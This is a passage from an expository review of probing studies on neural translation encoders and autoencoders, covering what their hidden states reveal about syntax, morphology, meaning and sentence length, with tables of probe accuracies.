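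The two results are compatible. A long non-linear computation recovers voice from the autoencoder's states, so the information is present, but a linear probe cannot read it. Shi and colleagues describe this inconsistently. In their opening example, they write that voice is no longer "easily accessed" from the autoencoder's vector, which is accurate. Later they write that the autoencoders "do not learn to record this information", which their experiment cannot establish. Elsewhere they describe their aim as finding out whether the states are arranged according to syntax, and a failed linear probe is good evidence about that.

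Two details of the experiment make even the weaker conclusion less certain. The decoder receives the states of both layers, while each probe was given only the cell states of one. Successful copying shows that these states together encode voice, but the information could in principle be divided between them so that neither layer's cell states are sufficient alone. The labels were also unbalanced, and a probe predicts "passive" only when it assigns that label a probability above one half. If the states raised the probability from 17 to 40 per cent for some sentences and lowered it for others, the probe would still predict "active" every time. Its accuracy would stay at the majority baseline, even though its loss would fall below the entropy of the label, which would show that the states contain some readable information about voice.

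Translation makes voice readable when copying does not, probably because the French verb depends on how "were" is used. "The firms were ready" calls for "étaient", while "the firms were sold" would usually become "ont été vendues". A copying decoder can write "were" in both cases without distinguishing them. An encoder that signals the difference in a simple form makes the French decoder's task easier. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

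Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but smaller than the voice result implies. Conneau and colleagues probed for tense with balanced labels and 100,000 training sentences. Their linear probe scored 80.0 per cent on an autoencoder's final states, where guessing would score 50, but this was below the 83.7 it scored on an untrained encoder and the 86.0 on an English–French encoder. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the score by 4.3 points on the autoencoder and 2.1 on the translation encoder, as one would expect if the autoencoder stored tense in a less linear form. These networks had the advantage of starting from ready-made word vectors, which those of Shi and colleagues may not have had. A linear probe on the plain average of a sentence's word vectors scored 87.8, higher than on any of the three encoders.

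Even a probe with a hidden layer sometimes does poorly. Zhang and Bowman trained an autoencoder without attention on 5 million sentences until it copied almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.1 (a perplexity of 1 means that the model assigns all the probability to the correct word at every step). They then probed its states for parts of speech, using a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The probe scored 70.7 per cent on the upper layer, far below the 89.9 per cent from giving each word its most frequent tag. But partway through a sentence, the upper layer doesn't need to contain the current word, because the lower layer can carry it, and the probe scored 92.1 per cent there. The evidence is therefore less clear than it is for voice, which has to be preserved to the end of the sentence somewhere in what the decoder receives.

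Conneau and colleagues also question the high probe scores on the translation encoders. They could not tell whether Shi and colleagues had controlled for sentence length or for words shared between training and test sentences, either of which can inflate a probe's score.

Length is unlikely to explain the results. In Conneau and colleagues' data, a classifier given only a sentence's length got its tense right 56.5 per cent of the time, and length could be read almost perfectly from their autoencoder. If length revealed voice or tense, the probes on Shi and colleagues' autoencoders should have benefited too. Shared words are harder to rule out. Both kinds of encoder were given the same sentences, but Conneau and colleagues found individual words easier to identify from their translation encoder than from their autoencoder, so shared words could have helped the translation encoder's probe more.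 Their own tense task excludes shared verb forms, and the translation encoder still leads the autoencoder there by 6 points with a linear probe. It leads by 7 points on the top-level constituents task, which they adopted from Shi and colleagues. Some of the original advantage therefore remains under better controls, though it looks much smaller.

### How far up the tree?

Parts of speech and smallest phrases describe only the bottom of a parse tree. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, tested higher levels by predicting the labels of each word's parent, grandparent and great-grandparent phrases. For "ready" in the example sentence, these are ADJP, VP and S. They trained an English–German translation system with attention and a four-layer bidirectional encoder, and probed each layer with a classifier with one hidden layer of 300 units. Layer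 0 in the table is the word vector before the encoder processes any context, and the baseline gives each word its most frequent label. The figures are percentages.

| Label | Baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 53.7 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
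| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 67.5 |

The higher the label in the tree, the deeper the layer that predicts it best. The improvement over the baseline is much greater for grandparents and great-grandparents (over 22 points) than for parts of speech (about 5), because knowing the word alone does little to predict the larger phrases around it. Blevins and colleagues found a similar shift towards deeper layers in a network for dependency parsing and in one for working out who did what to whom. In their language model, however, the second layer predicted all four labels best. They suggest that each layer builds more abstract structure from the simpler structure in the layer below.

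A second task in the same study fits this account less well. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. Blevins and colleagues trained a probe to predict from two words' states whether such a link joined them. Random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. For the translation encoder, the probe's accuracy was 61 per cent at layer 0, 73 per cent at layer 1, and 63 per cent at layers 2, 3 and 4.

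Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, got a different result on a related task. They gave a linear probe two words known to be linked and had it name the relation, such as subject or object. In most of their four-layer translation encoders, the probe was most accurate on the top layer. Accuracy rose most for relations that tend to span long distances, such as those between clauses, with gains of as much as 20 to 25 points between layers 1 and 4. Depth made little difference for determiners and auxiliary verbs, which usually stand next to the word they belong to. Deeper layers thus seem to make it easier to identify the type of a relation, but not to tell which words are related.

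The improvement in the higher layers depends on training. Each additional layer mixes in more context whatever the network has learned, which could raise accuracy by itself, so Belinkov and colleagues also tested untrained networks of the same design. Their accuracy fell sharply after layer 1, while that of the translation encoders rose to about 88 per cent at layer 4. An autoencoder, trained to copy its input, also improved with depth, but reached only about 80 per cent. Learning to translate therefore produces more improvement than learning to copy.

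However, a network can learn slightly more about grammar from language modelling than from translation. Zhang and Bowman trained several kinds of network on the same English text and compared them on predicting supertags, which are detailed grammatical labels. A bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences scored 92.5 per cent, slightly more than a translation encoder trained on 5 million (92.2). An untrained encoder scored 85.4, slightly more than the autoencoders at either training size (82.5 to 84.0, using their better layer).

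### Does the target language matter?

If an encoder learns grammar because its decoder needs it, different target languages might lead it to learn different grammar. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, tested this on about 11 million United Nations sentences available in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. They trained one system from English into each of the six languages, including an English-to-English autoencoder, so that all six learned from the same source sentences. The systems used attention and had four-layer encoders that read only forwards. Chang and Rafferty probed the top encoder layer for the same labels as Blevins and colleagues, training 20 probes for each combination of label and target language to average out chance differences.

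The target language had little effect on how much source grammar could be read from the encoders. On each of the three phrase labels, the five translation encoders scored within 2 points of one another, and all beat the per-word baseline. Scores for individual phrase types correlated above 0.98 between any two target languages. Translation quality varied far more, from 24.9 BLEU for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish, so differences in readable source grammar do not explain why some systems had higher BLEU scores than others.

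The autoencoder, which copied its input almost perfectly (99.9 BLEU), was the only network that did not consistently beat the baseline. Its failure is easier to explain than that of Shi and colleagues' autoencoder. With attention, the decoder can look up each word's state as it copies, so the state needs to identify little more than the word itself. A probe on such states should therefore do about as well as the per-word baseline.

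Every encoder scored slightly below the baseline on parts of speech, which was less expected. Blevins and colleagues had found accuracy well above the baseline at all four layers of their encoder. Chang and Rafferty suggest that parts of speech may be of little use for translation. Their encoders also read only forwards, so they had less context.

To find out which structures the encoders handled well, Chang and Rafferty compared the 50 sentences whose great-grandparent labels were most accurate to the 50 whose labels were least accurate. Infinitives ("to eat") occurred in 26 of the best sentences and 5 of the worst, and negation occurred in 13 of the best and 4 of the worst. Sixteen of the worst sentences, and none of the best, left out words that would have marked the structure, as in "He pronounced the homework [was] finished" or "Grant, [who is] the star baker". Ten of the worst put a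 clause before the verb that governs it, as in a quotation followed by "said Alex", and an encoder that reads only forwards could not anticipate that verb.

Chang and Rafferty conclude that the encoders rely on explicit cues such as "to" and "not". The worst sentences were more than twice as long as the best (21.7 words against 9.3), so they had more room for an omission. But they also had more room for infinitives and negation, which were rarer in them, so length cannot account for the whole pattern. The encoders also did well on some sentences without a marker. Nine of the best sentences contained a clause introduced by an earlier word, and six of those omitted "that", as in "The dog wished he was taller". In five of the six, the verb was one that people usually follow with a clause, so the verb itself could serve as the cue.

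These weaknesses could come from translation training or from the design of the network. Chang and Rafferty trained networks of the encoder's design directly on the phrase labels, using about 160,000 words of annotated text. These networks scored lower than the probes on translation encoders, which had been trained on millions of sentences, but they did poorly on the same sentences (a correlation of 0.84). A traditional parser with an explicit probabilistic grammar was 7 to 9 points less accurate overall than the two kinds of neural network, yet it did 9 points better than the translation encoders on their 50 worst sentences. Selection explains part of this reversal, because Chang and Rafferty chose those sentences for the translation encoders' failures, and a model with different mistakes was bound to look better on them. Even the directly trained networks, which were less accurate overall,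 did about 3 points better than the translation encoders there. The parser's larger advantage still suggests that some structures an explicit grammar can handle are hard for a forward-reading LSTM, whatever its training task.

### Would adding grammar help?

Shi and colleagues raised, but did not answer, the question of whether giving the encoder explicit syntactic information improves translation. Several groups had found that it did in recurrent systems, and Chang and Rafferty see a likely reason in the sentences where the grammar-based parser did better. Results for transformers were less encouraging. In *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019) used larger training sets and trained one attention component to produce the source sentence's dependency tree. The model learned the trees very easily and translation improved,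 but the researchers suspect the gain came from a simpler regularising effect on the attention weights rather than from the linguistic knowledge.

Research on grammar in neural networks has since moved largely to transformer language models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of these models, excluding recurrent networks and translation systems. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information, a share that may be inflated because positive results are easier to publish. The 56 that identified the best place to probe named the middle layers most often.

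The review also compares these results with behavioural tests, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one. On a widely used English test, the median model scored above 85 per cent on every kind of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, but below 75 per cent on several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as what a pronoun can refer to. Probing studies, however, report success about equally often for easy and hard phenomena. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not by itself reliably show how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

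## What do translation encoders retain about word forms and meaning?

Besides the grammar of a sentence, a translation system has to handle the forms of words (their morphology) and their meanings. The German verb "empfängt" ("receives") is third person, singular, present tense and indicative, and a full morphological tag records all four facts. Languages with rich morphology have many such forms, and any one of them may be rare. Belinkov and colleagues (2019) cite Huck and colleagues, who found only one form of the Czech word for "kneecap" in 50,000 sentence pairs and needed 50 million pairs to find every form.

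### Words as units and words as spellings

In a 2017 study of morphology, Belinkov and colleagues trained two-layer LSTM systems with attention on transcripts of TED talks. The systems translated between English and each of Arabic, German, French and Czech, and from Arabic into Hebrew and German. Probes then predicted each word's part of speech or its full morphological tag from the encoder's state for that word. Full tagging is harder, since the Arabic data have 1,969 full tags and only 42 parts of speech.

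The systems turned words into vectors in one of two ways. A word-based system looks up a vector for each word in its vocabulary and must treat all other words alike. A character-based system computes a word's vector from its spelling, using 1,000 small filters that scan the word six characters at a time. The rest of the encoder is the same in both. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in per cent, with word-based input before the slash and character-based input after it.

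| Translation | Hand-annotated tags | Automatic tags | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 80.3 / 93.7 | 89.6 / 95.4 | 24.7 / 28.4 |
| Arabic to Hebrew | 78.2 / 92.5 | 88.3 / 94.7 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| German to English | 87.7 / 94.6 | 93.5 / 94.6 | 29.6 / 30.4 |
| French to English | – | 94.6 / 95.6 | 37.8 / 38.8 |
| Czech to English | – | 75.7 / 79.1 | 23.2 / 25.4 |

Character-based input improved tagging accuracy in every case, and it improved translation too. For the Arabic–English encoder, it raised accuracy on full morphological tags from 67.7 to 81.7 per cent, close to a dedicated Arabic tagger's 84.1 per cent.

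Most of the advantage of using characters comes from rare words. For the Arabic–Hebrew encoder, characters added 14.3 points to part-of-speech accuracy overall but 37.6 points on words absent from the training data, and the gain shrank as word frequency rose. Rare words probably also explain why characters help Arabic more on the hand-annotated tags (13 points) than on the automatic ones (6 points). The hand-annotated text comes from outside the training talks, so more of its words are rare or absent in the training data.

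The errors fit this explanation. Arabic marks a definite noun with the prefix "Al-", and the probe often mistook definite nouns for indefinite ones when it used word-based states, but hardly ever when it used character-based states. Accuracy also rose much higher for plural nouns, which Arabic usually marks with a suffix. It barely changed for conjunctions and determiners, which are few and frequent.

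A character-based encoder receives the prefix that marks a noun as definite in its input, whereas a word-based system has to infer definiteness from how people use the noun. The character-based encoder's advantage in morphology therefore doesn't show that it learns more morphology from translating. The encoder does add something, at least in German, where the lead from using characters grew from 0.9 points before the encoder had processed any context to 1.6 points after its first layer.

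By 2019, most systems used subwords, which are pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, the standard method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so its pieces need not mean anything. In an example from Belinkov and colleagues' 2019 article, it splits "shooting" into "sho" and "oting", while Morfessor, a program that looks for meaningful parts, splits it into "shoot" and "ing". Belinkov and colleagues trained their translation systems on about 2.5 million sentence pairs and used linear probes. To represent a word made of several pieces, they took the state at its last piece, which worked better than averaging the states of all its pieces.

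Characters again worked best for morphology, followed by Morfessor's pieces, byte-pair pieces and whole words. For Czech, the probe scored 88.3 per cent with characters and 78.6 per cent with byte-pair pieces. But when the probe had to name the relation between two words, such as subject or object, subwords worked better than characters. Even whole words beat characters on relations of meaning. Character-based encoders often failed when the two words were far apart, perhaps because a gap of ten words is a gap of fifty or more characters. With an extra layer, they matched subwords on grammatical relations in one of the two language pairs that Belinkov and colleagues tried. The 2017 advice to use characters therefore holds for word forms but not for language in general.

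The 2019 article also added stricter comparisons. For full German tags, giving each word its most frequent tag was 68.3 per cent accurate, while the probe on a character-based translation encoder reached 80.5 per cent. A probe on a network trained on tagging instead of translation reached 89.6 per cent. Training on translation makes a good deal of morphology readable, though less than training on tagging does.

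### Form in the lower layers, meaning in the higher ones?

In the 2017 study, probes usually predicted word forms best from the first of the two encoder layers, though the differences were small. On word-based German states, part-of-speech accuracy was 91.1 per cent for the initial word vectors, 93.6 for layer 1 and 93.5 for layer 2. For French, the figures were 92.1, 95.1 and 94.6. Character-based Czech is an exception, with 79.1 per cent at layer 1 and 80.6 at layer 2, but these two numbers may be swapped, since the study's main results give 79.1 for layer 2.

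Adding a second layer, however, improved translation, by 1.1 BLEU for the word-based Arabic–Hebrew model. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher layers encode more about meaning, though they had not yet tested for meaning.

A companion study, *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018), used 66 semantic tags, which draw distinctions that parts of speech miss. "Herself" is a pronoun both in "Sarah bought herself a book" and in "Sarah herself bought a book", but it has a different semantic tag in each. Spanish uses "se" for the first and "misma" for the second, so distinguishing them helps a system translate them correctly. The tags also distinguish "this" from "that", people from places, and commas between list items from commas that introduce a description.

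Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues trained four-layer translation systems from English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, each on the same 2 million United Nations sentences, along with an English autoencoder. The table shows accuracy by layer, with the five translation encoders averaged. Layer 0 is the word vector, and the baseline gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Label | Encoder | Baseline | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
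|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Translation | 92.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Part of speech | Autoencoder | 92.0 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| Semantic tag | Translation | 82.0 | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Semantic tag | Autoencoder | 82.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.1 |

The translation encoders only match the baseline on parts of speech. The 2017 study had used only the much weaker majority baseline. The encoders beat the stronger baseline by about 6 points on semantic tags, so their states must contain information from the context.

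The evidence that lower layers encode form and higher layers encode meaning is limited. Part-of-speech tagging peaks at layer 1 for three target languages and at layer 4 for French and Spanish. Semantic tagging improves by 0.4 points between layers 1 and 4. This gain is statistically significant for every target language except Chinese, partly because the test set is large (265,500 words). Letting the encoder read in both directions improved semantic tagging by 3 to 4 points, far more than depth did. The 2019 article repeats these results and reports a significant gain from layer 4 "with all target languages", but its target languages do not include Chinese.

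The gains from depth were largest for discourse relations, where a word such as "after" or "because" joins two clauses. Probes on layer 1 tended to mistake "after" for an ordinary preposition, while probes on layer 4 got it right. Layer 1 did better on words of necessity, possibility and negation, such as "must", "may" and "not". These words are few and mostly unambiguous, so a probe can memorise them.

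Some of the apparent errors at layer 4 come from incorrect labels. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues examined the first three cases in which layer 1's probe agreed with the automatic label for "and" but layer 4's probe did not. In two of them, the label was wrong and layer 4's probe had correctly predicted that "and" joined clauses. The measured advantage of layer 4 may therefore be slightly too small.

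For relations of meaning between two words, the 2019 article found the best results at layer 3 or 4. Deeper layers helped most with looser relations, such as accompaniment ("He works without his glasses") and location, and least with tight ones, such as the link between "about" and a quantity. The distance between the two words explains only part of this difference. Linking words such as "hence" are on average nearly eight words from the verb they attach to, yet deeper layers hardly helped with them, presumably because they too are easy to memorise.

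In the article, Belinkov and colleagues also found that combining the states of all four layers gave better results than any single layer, for both morphology and grammatical relations. They conclude that each kind of information is partly distributed across layers. Some of the gain could also come from the probe, which had four times as many inputs.

Distinguishing word senses is a more direct test of meaning. "Bank" should become "banque" in French if it holds money and "rive" if it borders a river, but the word has the same form and part of speech in both senses. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that in 2018 Marvin and Koehn found higher encoder layers no better than lower ones at separating senses. They concluded that encoders do not record enough of the relevant context.

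The 2019 study compared word vectors with the states at each layer of recurrent and transformer encoders, and reached the opposite conclusion. The first layer's states carried a lot of information about word senses, and higher layers carried more. The semantic tagging results are consistent with the first-layer finding, since nearly all of the improvement in tagging comes from that layer. They also suggest that the further gain from higher layers can be too small for a modest experiment to detect.

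The broad pattern found in LSTMs also appears in transformers. According to Belinkov and colleagues' 2019 article, Raganato and Tiedemann found that the lower layers of transformer translation encoders did better on parts of speech and shallow syntax, while the higher layers did better on semantic tags.

### Why copying teaches less than translating

In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues trained translation systems on the same Arabic sentences paired with English, German or Hebrew translations. They could predict Arabic morphology most accurately from the encoder trained to translate into English, which has little morphology, and least accurately from the one trained to translate into Hebrew, which has rich morphology and resembles Arabic. This was surprising because an encoder might be expected to learn more about Arabic word forms when its decoder has to produce a language with rich morphology.

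The order matched translation quality, so the English system may simply have been better trained. Later results support this. When Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues trained on 200,000 sentences, top-layer part-of-speech accuracy for English varied by 1.4 points across Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian. With 2 million, it varied by 0.5. Chinese trailed the best language by 2.6 points with the smaller set and 2.0 with the larger, so more data did not remove the effect entirely. According to the 2019 article, Bisazza and Tump got conflicting results in a similar experiment with finer distinctions.

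Training one system on several languages has a clearer benefit. In the 2019 article, accuracy on full Czech tags rose from 78.9 per cent for a Czech–English system to 82.1 per cent for a system of the same size that translated four languages into English, and to 84.0 per cent for a larger multilingual system. Enlarging the Czech–English system lowered its score to 77.7 per cent. The multilingual systems also trained on four times as many sentence pairs, so the extra data may explain some of their advantage. On grammatical relations, the larger multilingual system did worse than the Czech–English system.

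Translation quality cannot fully explain how well an encoder's states predict word forms. An Arabic autoencoder reproduced its test sentences extremely well, yet its states predicted word forms less accurately than those of the translation systems. Autoencoders also did worse in other languages. Part-of-speech accuracy for German was 93.5 per cent with the encoder that translated into English and 89.3 per cent with the autoencoder. For Czech, the figures were 75.7 and 71.8 per cent.

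As in Chang and Rafferty's autoencoder, states that identify little more than their own words are enough for a high BLEU score. The state for "firms" need not be close to the states for other plural nouns, or contain information from the surrounding words about the role of "firms" in the sentence. A translation decoder benefits from both, because it has to choose an ending for "firms" in the new language, and words with similar roles often require similar choices.

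In English, the gap between the autoencoder and the translation encoders opens in the layers that can mix in context. At layer 0, the autoencoder is within 0.6 points of the translation encoders on both kinds of tag, so learning to copy produces word vectors that are nearly as good. By layer 4, it has lost everything it gained at layer 1 on parts of speech and is 6 points behind on semantic tags, although it copies at 96.6 BLEU. Its upper layers seem to pass on the word's identity in a form that suits copying but is harder for the probe to decode.

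The tags may still be present in the states taken together, as with voice in Shi and colleagues' autoencoder, but the probe here received only one word's state.

Training a model to translate may make meaning especially easy to recover from its hidden states. Belinkov and colleagues report that, in other work by their group, states from language models were about as useful as those from translation systems for predicting parts of speech and morphology, but less useful for predicting semantic tags.

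### A corrected result about the decoder

The 2017 study also probed decoders. In the conference version, Belinkov and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent on the Arabic encoder to 43.9 per cent on the Arabic decoder, and they concluded that the decoder "learns very little about word structure". In a later version of the paper, they replaced the decoder results with very different numbers.

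| System | Change to the system | Decoder accuracy, original | Decoder accuracy, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic | none | 43.9 | 86.7 |
| English to Arabic | no attention | 50.4 | 85.5 |
| English to Arabic | character-based input | 44.5 | 91.1 |
| English to German | none | 53.6 | 94.3 |
| English to Czech | none | 36.3 | 71.9 |
| German to English | none | 53.3 | 93.3 |
| French to English | none | 54.1 | 94.4 |

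An appendix to the revised version lists the old numbers (53.6, 36.3, 53.3, 54.1 and 43.9 per cent) as accuracies for predicting the tag of the next word from the decoder's state. During these tests the decoder receives the correct translation one word at a time. After it receives "étaient" in "les entreprises étaient prêtes", one can probe its state for the tag of "étaient" or for the tag of "prêtes", the word it is about to choose. The original experiment had evidently paired each state with the tag of the next word instead of the tag of the word just received.

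The revision overturns two conclusions. The decoder's states are nearly as informative about the current word as the encoder's, and attention no longer appears to harm them. In the original figures, removing attention raised the decoder's accuracy by 6 points, so Belinkov and colleagues argued that with attention the decoder did not need to represent words well. In the revised figures, removing it lowers accuracy by about a point. The encoder's scores are the same in both versions, and removing attention lowers its accuracy much more, from 89.6 to 74.1 per cent.

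The appendix reinterprets the earlier results, arguing that the decoder predicts the next word mostly in its output layer, which turns the state into probabilities for words. But that layer's only input is the state, so the state must contain whatever information the layer uses to predict the next word. A low score might mean that the probe could not read this information, or that the next word was hard to predict, since a sentence has many acceptable translations and the probe had to match the one in the test set.

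Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017) had already built on the original result in *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*. They tried to explain why the decoder learned less morphology than the encoder and to make up the difference. Giving the decoder explicit morphological information improved translation by 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU. This improvement does not depend on the faulty comparison, although that comparison was the reason to expect it.

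The results in the 2019 article agree with the revised numbers. Belinkov and colleagues found no consistent difference between encoders and decoders on morphology, and in several cases the decoder did better, even though it processes the sentence in only one direction.

### Can encoder states support inferences?

Tags describe single words. In *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) tested for sentence-level meaning using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the context) supports another (the hypothesis). They used three sets of sentence pairs, each built around one aspect of meaning.

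- Semantic proto-roles are properties of the participants in an event, such as being aware or causing a change. From "Berry Rejoins WPP Group" it follows that "Berry was sentient".
- Pronoun resolution requires working out whom a pronoun refers to. "Sara adopted Jill, she wanted a child" does not support "Sara adopted Jill, Jill wanted a child".
- Paraphrase pairs swap one expression for another. "Iran possesses five research reactors" supports "Iran has five research reactors".

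Poliak and colleagues trained translation systems from English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and German. They ran the context and the hypothesis separately through each frozen English encoder and saved the final states in both reading directions as a vector $v$ for the context and a vector $u$ for the hypothesis. A linear probe then predicted the answer from both vectors. The last column below gives the accuracy of a network that other researchers had trained directly on each kind of inference.

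| Test | Majority baseline | Translation encoders | Network trained for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-roles | 65 | 72.1–74.2 | 80.6 |
| Pronouns | 50 | 49.8–50.0 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57 | 54.3–56.2 | 80.5 |

Poliak and colleagues concluded that translation encoders might learn most about proto-roles, do not focus on pronouns, and may capture paraphrase poorly. The encoders scored 46 to 48 per cent on a fourth, more general set of inferences with three possible answers, compared with a baseline of 36 per cent.

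Poliak and colleagues had doubts about the proto-role result from the start. The encoders beat the baseline on only 6 of 16 properties, including awareness, volition and causing something to happen. These properties are typical of agents, and in English the agent is usually the grammatical subject. The probe might therefore be detecting grammatical information, which earlier studies had already found in such encoders.

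*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, a parallel study with the same first author, raised a more serious objection. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained models on ten inference datasets with the context removed. If the task depends on comparing two sentences, such models should do no better than the majority baseline, but on many of the datasets they did much better. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge that these models also beat the translation encoders on proto-roles, paraphrase and the general set.

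The proto-role scores for individual properties suggest how this is possible. The hypothesis names the property in question, and for most properties one answer is far more common than the other. For whether the participant was stationary, for example, the same answer is correct in 96 per cent of cases. Ignoring the context and always giving the more common answer for each property would score an average of 74.7 per cent if all 16 properties count equally, which is higher than the score of any translation encoder. The 65 per cent baseline is too low because it gives the same answer for every property.

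The form of the probe adds to the problem. For a yes-or-no answer, a linear probe on the two vectors computes

$$s = w_v \cdot v + w_u \cdot u + b$$

The linear probe scores the context and the hypothesis separately and adds the results, so it cannot check whether the two match. It can still do well if hypotheses alone reveal the answer. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues found no major differences with non-linear probes or other ways of combining the vectors, so the linear form is unlikely to account for all the failures, though it is poorly suited to a task that requires comparing sentences.

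In the paraphrase pairs, grammaticality is another clue to the label, because swapping in a paraphrase can make a sentence ungrammatical, and ungrammatical hypotheses in this dataset are more often unsupported. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* reports that, in a sample of 200 hypotheses, 20 per cent of those the model correctly judged unsupported were grammatical, compared with 68 per cent of those it wrongly judged unsupported. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern with their probe on the English–Spanish encoder, which was 59.1 per cent accurate when the swapped expressions had different parts of speech and 52.6 per cent accurate when they had the same one.

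The encoders' low score on paraphrase is therefore hard to interpret as a failure to represent meaning. A model could score well on this dataset by detecting bad grammar, without understanding paraphrase, yet the probe still scored poorly. One likely reason is that the probe used only the encoder's two final states. Because these systems used attention, those states did not have to summarise the sentence, and information missing from them could have been readable elsewhere in the encoder.

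The pronoun test is less open to shortcuts, because its dataset balances grammatical clues and the hypothesis-only model is not reported to beat the encoders on it. But the test had only 2,000 training pairs, while the other two had over 120,000 each, and the network trained for inference did no better than chance either. The failure may reflect the difficulty of the task more than any deficiency of translation encoders.

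Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues argue that the hypothesis-only results require a re-evaluation of the majority baseline but do not invalidate their method. A fairer test would train the same probe on $u$ alone and measure how much $v$ adds. Without that comparison, 74 per cent on proto-roles is no evidence that the encoder represents who did what in the context, because the probe could have reached that score from the hypothesis alone.

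## How much of the source sentence can be recovered from its vector?

Tense, part of speech and semantic tags are labels that linguists assign to a sentence. The number of words in a sentence, which words they are and their order are simpler properties. Recovering all three completely from a vector would mean recovering the sentence.

### Length, words and order

Adi and colleagues designed a probing task for each of these properties and compared two kinds of sentence vector. One was the final output of an LSTM autoencoder trained on 1 million Wikipedia sentences. The other was the average of the sentence's word vectors, which does not depend on word order. Both kinds ranged in size from 100 to 1,000 numbers. The probe had one hidden layer.

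For length, the probe predicted which of eight ranges the sentence fell into, such as 5 to 8 words. For word content, it received the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and predicted whether that word occurred in the sentence. For order, it received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which came first.

The larger autoencoders scored 82 to 87 per cent on sentence length, compared with 45 to 65 per cent for averaged word vectors and 20 per cent for always guessing the most common range. The largest autoencoder reached 91 per cent on word order, compared with up to 70 per cent for the averages and 50 per cent for guessing. Averages with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the autoencoders by a wide margin on word content.

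An average of word vectors should not reveal word order, yet a probe given one can tell which of two words came first with 70 per cent accuracy. Most of that accuracy comes from typical English word order. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the probe the two words alone, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, because some words usually precede others. Accuracy fell far more when they did the same with the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's vectors do carry the order of the particular sentence.

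The average reveals length through its norm, which is its length as a geometric vector. Suppose that a sentence has $n$ words and that their vectors $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ are independent, with $d$ entries that each have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Positive and negative entries partly cancel when they are averaged, and they cancel more fully as $n$ grows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \right\|^2 = \frac{d\sigma^2}{n}$$

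The norm therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 20-word sentence has about half the norm of a five-word one, but going from 40 words to 45 lowers the norm by only 6 per cent, so length is harder to recover from the vectors of long sentences. Adi and colleagues tested whether the length predictions depended on particular words by replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy dropped only slightly.

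A weighted sum cannot compute a norm, since a vector and its negative have the same norm but opposite weighted sums. A linear probe should therefore be worse at predicting sentence length than a probe with a hidden layer. In the later study by Conneau and colleagues, the linear probe scored 54.8 per cent on averaged vectors and the probe with a hidden layer scored 66.6. The linear probe still did far better than guessing (20 per cent). It may have used the full stop, which appears exactly once in most sentences and so contributes $1/n$ of the average in a sentence of $n$ tokens.

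Adi and colleagues also fed the autoencoder sentences with their words shuffled. The largest model's BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2, but the three probes did almost as well as before. Although reproducing a sentence proves that the vector contains it, a failure to do so may only mean that the decoder relies on word sequences it learned in training.

### Ten tasks and an untrained rival

Conneau and colleagues extended the approach to ten probing tasks and three encoder designs. Two were bidirectional LSTMs, one of which formed the sentence vector from its final states and the other by max pooling over all positions. The third was a convolutional network, which combines each word with its neighbours in a fixed window. They trained each design to translate English into French, German or Finnish, to copy its input, to write parse trees, to predict the next sentence, or to judge whether one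 sentence supports another. They also tested each design with random weights.

The table shows the probe's percentage accuracy on the final states of the first design and on the plain average of the word vectors that all the encoders took as input. The probe has a hidden layer for every task except word content, where a linear probe did better.

| What the probe predicts | Majority baseline | Average of word vectors | Untrained | Autoencoder | English–French |
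|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 99.3 | 83.5 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 43.8 | 23.3 | 55.6 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
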